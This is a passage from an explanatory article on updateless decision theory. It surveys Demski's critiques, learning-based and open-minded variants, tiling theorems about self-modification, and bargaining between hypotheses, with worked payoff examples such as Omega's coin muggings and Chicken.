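Several commenters on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* looked for a way around this. Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for muggings at the start and immediately decide what to do about each. Demski answered that its initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to spot them. Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, so that even earlier beliefs decide how to use the beliefs at step *f*(*n*), which in turn decide how to use the final ones. Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had tried something like this.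 Extra stages protect the agent from learning too much, but they also give more influence to a very early and very silly version of it. Soto saw this as another case of his general trade-off, which an agent escapes only if it has already thought hard about which facts to ignore or has a lucky prior.

In reply to Ngo, Demski proposed looking for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an AI should be updateless about. He wrote that an AI that errs towards updatelessness may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that errs the other way may miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse.

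The discussion that raises the doubt about counterlogical mugging also offers a partial rule for what to learn first. The agent can safely learn anything that the predictor will hold fixed when it imagines the other outcome. Suppose Omega will give an agent $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. An earlier bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, matches this one 75% of the time. An agent that is always willing to pay averages ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or $0.50. One that looks at the earlier bit first, and is willing to pay only if that bit is 1, averages ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or about $0.63. Looking first is therefore worthwhile if Omega keeps the earlier bit fixed when it imagines the later one being different. If Omega would change both bits, the agent should choose its policy without looking. The agent must therefore already know a good deal about its predictor to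 use the rule.

Wei Dai pointed out that the dilemma gets worse when several groups are building AIs. Each group has a reason to give its AI less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that the AI commits before its rivals do and doesn't learn of their commitments first.

### Two updateless drivers

Demski's 2019 case against UDT centers on the same problem, which he explains with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each most wants to keep going while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. An updateless driver beats an updateful one by committing to keep going whatever happens. The updateful driver can work out that its opponent has committed, so it does best to swerve. The updateless driver can also commit to ignoring bullies, so that nobody gains by bullying it.

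Suppose both drivers are updateless. Say a driver scores 1 if it keeps going and the other swerves, −1 if it swerves and the other keeps going, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. If a driver treats the other's choice as independent of its own, keeping going has the higher expected value when it thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. If both drivers start out that confident, they will both commit to keep going, and crash. Either could have avoided the crash by finding out what the other was going to do, but the other can bully a driver who finds out before choosing.

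An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game and wants to know how everyone will respond. When two such agents meet, Demski writes, the result is "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one action, and has to do it in less time and in a way simple enough for the other to predict.

Chicken has more than one equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither player can improve on by changing only their own choice. The players need some way to settle on the same one. Most accounts of how they do this involve learning, either from playing the game many times or from imagining many rounds of it. Repetition creates another problem, because under the Folk Theorem repeated games have a great many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. Still, Demski could find no natural account that didn't involve learning.

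Demski found signs of learning even in agents that seem to work by pure logic. FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. When its behaviour is calculated step by step, it looks like a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. Demski said he was conveying intuitions and was far from proving anything. He also allowed that the learning might be purely logical, in which case an agent could stay updateless about what it observes.

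The argument extends to moral theories in which people agree on rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. A single agent can coordinate with itself this way because all its possible selves start from the same prior, but different agents may not share one. People's beliefs largely match because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, but behind the veil they would have to set that learning aside.

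One commenter denied that thinking longer lets anyone exploit a UDT agent. If a clever opponent in a game of Chicken turns itself into a madman who never swerves, the agent can refuse to swerve as well, and an opponent who foresees this won't become a madman. The commenter then wrote a precise version of UDT for playing Chicken, which searches for proofs about what each of its actions would lead to. Another commenter said they would never swerve against this agent, because it would simulate them, see this, and swerve itself. The first commenter conceded that this person would win. This supports Demski, because the UDT agent loses by working out what its opponent will do.

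Another objection, credited to cousin_it, was that games with several players have no best player, since how well a strategy does depends on who else is playing, so it is unfair to blame UDT for not being the best. The reply in the thread was that nobody had asked for a best player. With one agent, decision theory can at least identify the best policy given the agent's uncertainty, which is a fairly satisfying analysis. UDT provides no comparable analysis of games with several players.

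A third commenter argued that any decision theory people devise may have flaws that others can exploit, so it would be better to spend superhuman amounts of computing on finding those flaws than on following any one theory. The reply was that an agent that thinks for that long may become too hard to predict, and so miss chances to cooperate.

Demski suggested that an agent should learn to be updateless. Its designers would give up on a fixed prior and look for a way of learning that ends up handling the problems UDT gets right. Agents that had learned about the same world might also construct veils of ignorance similar enough to let them coordinate, though he described this benefit as unclear. He also allowed that the answer might be a more radical departure from UDT.

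## Proposals to update slowly or revise the prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gave the first precise form of Demski's 2019 idea that an agent should learn to be updateless. It states two conditions a learning agent might meet. Both refer to a sequence of beliefs, where P_0 is the agent's starting prior and P_n is what that prior would become if the agent updated on everything it had observed by time *n*.

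Eventual Learning requires the agent, at each time *t*, to follow UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where *f* grows without bound. The prior eventually incorporates every observation, so the agent eventually stops optimizing for worlds that its evidence has ruled out.

Learning-UDT requires that for every *n* there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under P_n. Since *n* can be 0, the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its starting prior, as well as under each of its later beliefs.

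The two conditions differ when Omega asks for money every week because of one coin toss. Paying for ever is best according to P_0, but refusing is best according to P_1, which includes the fact that the coin fell tails. Eventual Learning resolves the conflict by requiring the agent to eventually act on P_1. Learning-UDT can't be met, because no behaviour is best under both. It is therefore largely a requirement on the prior, which mustn't contain links between worlds that stay relevant for ever. Demski didn't know whether anyone could construct such a prior that was also rich enough to learn from.

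An agent with *f*(*t*) = *t* satisfies Eventual Learning even though it always uses its fully updated beliefs and is therefore simply updateful. To stay updateless about recent events, an agent needs an *f* that lags behind *t*. Demski gives this warning about Learning-UDT, but it fits Eventual Learning better, because an updateful agent that met a new coin every week would refuse every time and so would never satisfy P_0.

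Demski didn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality. He used it mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn.

### Nine payments and then none

The numbers in this example don't come from Demski. Let *f*(*t*) be *t*/10 rounded down, and suppose that Omega first visits in week 1, when the agent learns that the coin fell tails. In weeks 1 to 9, *f*(*t*) is 0, so the agent uses P_0 and pays. In week 10 it switches to P_1, which takes the result into account, and it never pays on that coin again.

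If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the same agent always pays, which gives the combination Demski wants. In week *t* its working prior includes only what it had seen by week *t*/10, so it still treats that week's coin as undecided.

The delay grows as the agent gets older. If Omega tosses a coin in week 100 and reuses the result every week, the result doesn't enter the working prior until week 1,000, so the agent pays 900 times.

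Stopping is a loss by the agent's original standard. Suppose the agent values money linearly and discounts each week by a factor of 0.99. Under P_0 every payment is worth $4,950, so the payments the agent will refuse from week 10 onwards are worth $4,950 × 0.99^9 ÷ 0.01, or about $452,000 as valued in week 1. Before the toss, the agent would pay up to that sum for a device that forced it to keep paying. It would still want the device after seeing tails, because it judges by P_0 until the end of week 9.

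The critic in Demski's imagined dialogue makes this objection in general terms, arguing that an agent that updates is dynamically inconsistent and so has an incentive to make itself updateless. If the agent in the example can rewrite itself, it will do so before week 10, and it will never learn in the way Eventual Learning was meant to ensure.

A longer delay weakens the incentive. For the coin that Omega tosses in week 100, the refusals begin 900 weeks later, and the refused payments have a week-100 value of only about $58. But the agent is equally slow to act on anything else it learns that week.

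The critic also rejected the proposal to keep UDT but choose a prior that limits the links between worlds. The critic said this amounts to advising people to be deluded unless reality limits those links too. Demski conceded that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World or endless muggings on one coin. He compared the restriction to the assumption, common in the study of learning, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes that about the real world, but an agent that might die from any experiment can't rationally explore. He also suspected that a finite agent can believe in only finitely many specific links at a time, which might provide the limit without a special assumption.

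### Whether UDT would leave itself alone

Demski's first reply to the incentive objection was that UDT might not pass the critic's test either. A decision theory "tiles" if an agent that uses it does not want to replace it, in itself or its successors. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles. He expected an agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself out of ignorance. He also argued that if he could see that UDT had a learning problem, a rational agent could see it too.

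The following March, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) published theorems in *Understanding Trust*. For UDT 1.1, the version that ranks whole policies, they gave a very short proof that a self-modifying policy can't be strictly better than every policy without self-modification. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces, and for any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. They found this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision it can't predict.

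UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, is more realistic in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. One proof for UDT 1.0 rules out this failure by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it would actually take. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

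Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure without knowing what that procedure will output. It needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as behaving identically and already having that response.
- The agent expects the best joint choice to be at least as valuable as it really is, even before it knows what that choice is.
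- The best response to one observation stays the best when the agent also takes into account its best response to another.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0.

The third assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

These theorems weaken Demski's first reply. They show that, at least under idealised assumptions, UDT with a fixed prior has no reason to rewrite itself, which is roughly what the critic had supposed. They don't cover an agent whose working prior moves from P_0 to P_1. Paying for ever and stopping after nine weeks are different outward behaviours, so the assumption behind the first theorem doesn't make them equally good, and the $452,000 incentive remains. But tiling doesn't improve a prior. A UDT agent that refuses Omega because of imaginary lizards may have no reason to rewrite itself, and will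 keep refusing.

It is doubtful that UDT tiles outside those assumptions. Lukas Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that when an EDT agent rewrites itself, its successor tries to benefit the agents its parent's decision was correlated with, and ignores its own new correlations. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post thought the argument applied to UDT too. A later decision may be correlated with things that the earlier one wasn't, and the earlier agent has no reason to let those new correlations guide its successor.

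Demski replied that one could rule this out by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. The second assumption listed above has much the same effect. The commenter agreed that this would probably work but thought it was a lot to assume. A person deciding how to program an AI is probably correlated mostly with other people and other evolved species, while a superintelligence making the same choice a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences.

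Later work relaxes other parts of the proof. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The follow-up drops the special class of self-modifying actions that always work and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) replaces the chess-move assumption with an error that shrinks as the agent learns. Given some further conditions, the average gain the agent sees in rewriting itself falls to zero. But the proof uses the agent's beliefs at a single moment to evaluate both keeping the rule and changing it, so it doesn't establish whether earlier beliefs would endorse what later beliefs recommend.

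### When UDT already acts as if it had updated

*Understanding Trust* also returns to learning. A finite agent that hasn't yet had time to think has what the paper calls a "terrible" prior, and Demski and colleagues want a form of UDT that would still work despite such a prior. They start from a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice flips, then makes the real one. Omega asks for $10 if the agent loses and may pay $100 if it wins.

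Suppose that when the agent wins, Omega asks what the agent would have done after the practice flips it actually saw. The agent should then estimate the bias from those flips and agree to pay if the chance of losing is below 10/11. After ten practice flips that all went against it, the estimated chance of losing is 11/12, so it should refuse.

Suppose instead that Omega pays the $100 with the probability that the agent would have handed over the $10, averaged over all the practice flips the agent might have seen. The agent should then hand over the $10 no matter what the flips show. As in the earlier case of the two related bits, UDT 1.1 learns from the flips exactly when Omega holds them fixed.

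If a finite agent could treat the results of its own thinking the same way, it would act as though it had updated whenever that was advantageous, and its poor early beliefs would do less harm. Demski and colleagues don't know how to achieve this. One obstacle is that the agent's "observation" would be its entire state of belief, and a statement describing that state is far larger than any the agent has yet assigned a probability.

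### Doubting one's own prior

Demski's other reply to the critic doesn't depend on tiling. The critic holds that an agent must trust its own prior, and cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. An agent that rates possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions will tend to rate its own highest.

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. If she trusts him completely and learns that he gives rain a probability of 70%, she will too. The critic says that Alice's prior already handles this, since she will use Bob's beliefs once she learns them. Demski points out that her prior would then have to contain every set of beliefs Bob might have, even though his beliefs may be as large and complicated as her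 own.

The critic could accept this and still regard updating as only a substitute for ideal UDT. Demski therefore considers the AI that has to work out which of two priors is the human one. The critic agrees that this AI should update on the answer. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse, and so they also have a reason not to be purely updateless.

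One commenter asked why this kind of update should be safe, since the prior an agent comes to endorse is one more fact about the world, and a predictor could punish the agent for responding to it. Demski was willing to assume that this wouldn't happen in order to get clean results, as long as the theory still behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed.

The example gives a good reason to update on some things, but under Eventual Learning the agent updates on everything. When the agent stops paying in week 10, it has only stopped treating the toss as undecided, and hasn't discovered that one half was the wrong prior for it. Someone could therefore accept Demski's argument about the AI and still pay Omega every week.

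### Revising the prior instead of updating it

An earlier proposal, *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), draws that line more clearly. It concerns agents that haven't yet thought of some possibility that matters. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it asks what prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new possibility and keep to its plan.

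They use a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move. Alice scores −10 in a crash, −1 if she swerves while the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares and it swerves. She thinks all predictors respond sensibly to her policy, so she plans to always dare and expects the predictor to swerve. After the predictor dares, it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever she does.

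Suppose she decides that she should have given the crazy type a probability of one half. Always daring would then have been worth −5 on average, compared with −1 for swerving when the predictor dares, so she swerves. She has changed her prior and remains updateless relative to the new one, whereas an updateful agent would keep the old prior and condition on the predictor having dared.

A sensible predictor can exploit this by daring in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, since an agent that endorses its revised prior has no good reason to follow a policy that is worse by that prior.

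Their agent might also want to become closed-minded, though they think it would need a particular reason. Staying open-minded might take more computation or lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't now endorse. Other agents might treat a closed-minded agent differently, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to predict and so makes a more effective commitment.

Open-mindedness in this sense doesn't stop the weekly payments, because the agent knew from the start that the coin could land either way. It helps with Lizard World only if the agent concludes on reflection that it initially gave the lizards too much weight. A commenter on Demski's post who had worked on the original proposal confirmed that the proposal covered both newly noticed possibilities and philosophical reflection on how to set priors. LessWrong's reference entry, which Demski last edited in May 2026, uses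 the term more broadly, for theories that let an agent's probabilities change somewhat without full updating.

Martín Soto's "slow-learning policy selection" is closer to Eventual Learning. Unlike in Demski's policy selection, the early stage, which chooses the policy, keeps learning, though much more slowly than the later stage. If the early stage chooses a policy of paying Omega, the agent pays for a long time, but the early stage may eventually change that policy. Soto thinks that real agents are more like this than like UDT, and that any problem this approach leaves unsolved can't be solved.

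### Bargaining between possible worlds

Demski hoped that an agent could accept some of Omega's repeated offers and refuse others, getting part of the benefit of updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any one world. A commenter objected that this doesn't remove the conflict, since in any single decision the agent still has to choose between using what it knows and ignoring it. Demski thought the two views were compatible because his was about repeated situations, but he needed a reason for paying a particular number of times.

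Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested using bargaining, with the possible worlds treated as parties to a negotiation so that none can demand unlimited sacrifices from the others. A footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a simple example in which Omega will come five times because of one coin flip. The agent starts with $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth in the heads world and the tails world.

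| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. An agent that maximised expected wealth would pay all five times, because each payment adds $4,950 whatever has gone before.

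This result depends on assuming that each world would be left with nothing if the negotiation failed. If the agent could refuse and keep its $500 in both worlds, any deal would leave the tails world worse off, so it wouldn't agree to one. Demski acknowledged that the heads world has nothing to offer in return, and vaguely imagined the payments as part of some larger bargain.

*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite rule. The parties are now hypotheses, such as "people value puppies" and "people value rainbows", and if they can't agree, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. The rule picks the policy that maximizes the product of each hypothesis's gain over that fallback. This policy is still the best one under some fixed prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, but not under the "honest" prior, which represents the agent's actual beliefs.

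In the case where both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, the fallback is to make whatever people value, which gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Filling both worlds with rainbows would give them 0 and 200. The puppy hypothesis would lose 90, so the rule rejects the all-rainbow policy that plain UDT would choose. (It is indifferent, however, between giving people what they value and giving them the opposite, because such hypotheses don't care which world the puppies are in.)

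Lizard World is harder for this rule because the lizards reward updateful behaviour, which is also the fallback. If the only hypotheses are Lizard World and an Earth with Omega's usual offer, the fallback already refuses Omega and earns the lizards' reward. Paying Omega would leave the Lizard World hypothesis worse off, so no bargain includes paying, and the agent still refuses on Earth. However, the rule would protect Earth from lizards who demanded something an updateful agent wouldn't do, such as giving away its savings.

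Whether the agent pays also depends on which hypotheses are treated as parties. If heads and tails are separate parties, the agent never pays Omega in a single mugging. If "Omega has tossed a fair coin" is one party, paying gives that party an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays.

Demski acknowledged that the proposal has trouble with opposing hypotheses. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, no policy can benefit both, so the product of gains is never above zero. The rule is then indifferent between the fallback and policies that would help all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the fallback for some without harming others. He suggested requiring agreement only from a large enough coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes people's real values. A commenter noticed the simpler flaw that two losses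 multiply to a positive number, so a policy with a loss of 50 under each of two hypotheses would score 2,500 unless the rule excludes such cases.

### Committing with present knowledge

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), an essay that grew partly out of conversations with Demski and Garrabrant, questions whether consistency deserves so much weight. The usual arguments for Bayesian probability are about consistency. Someone with inconsistent beliefs can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. UDT extends this demand over time, so that the agent's actions always agree with its earliest beliefs, its prior. But a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistakes. Ordinary Bayesians with reasonable priors can expect evidence to bring them into agreement, and an updateless agent gives up this protection against a bad prior.

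According to the essay, it is also unclear how early those beliefs should be. If other agents might have examined the agent's code before deciding whether to create it, the logic of UDT suggests using beliefs from before the agent existed, which would include no knowledge of the universe. If the agent is also updateless about mathematics, an early mathematical mistake may make it follow a bad strategy forever.

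The proposed alternative is son of EDT, the agent that an EDT agent would turn itself into. An EDT agent uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future, and commits to it. It does well in the problems it foresees, which is a reasonable requirement according to the essay. It can also use any mathematics it has worked out by the time it commits, and it may need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself.

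This moves the difficulty to the moment of commitment. An agent that can modify itself as soon as it starts running may commit while it still knows almost nothing. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* acknowledges that son of EDT would then inherit many of UDT's problems. It attributes these problems more to the circumstances than to the theory, because letting a new agent modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.
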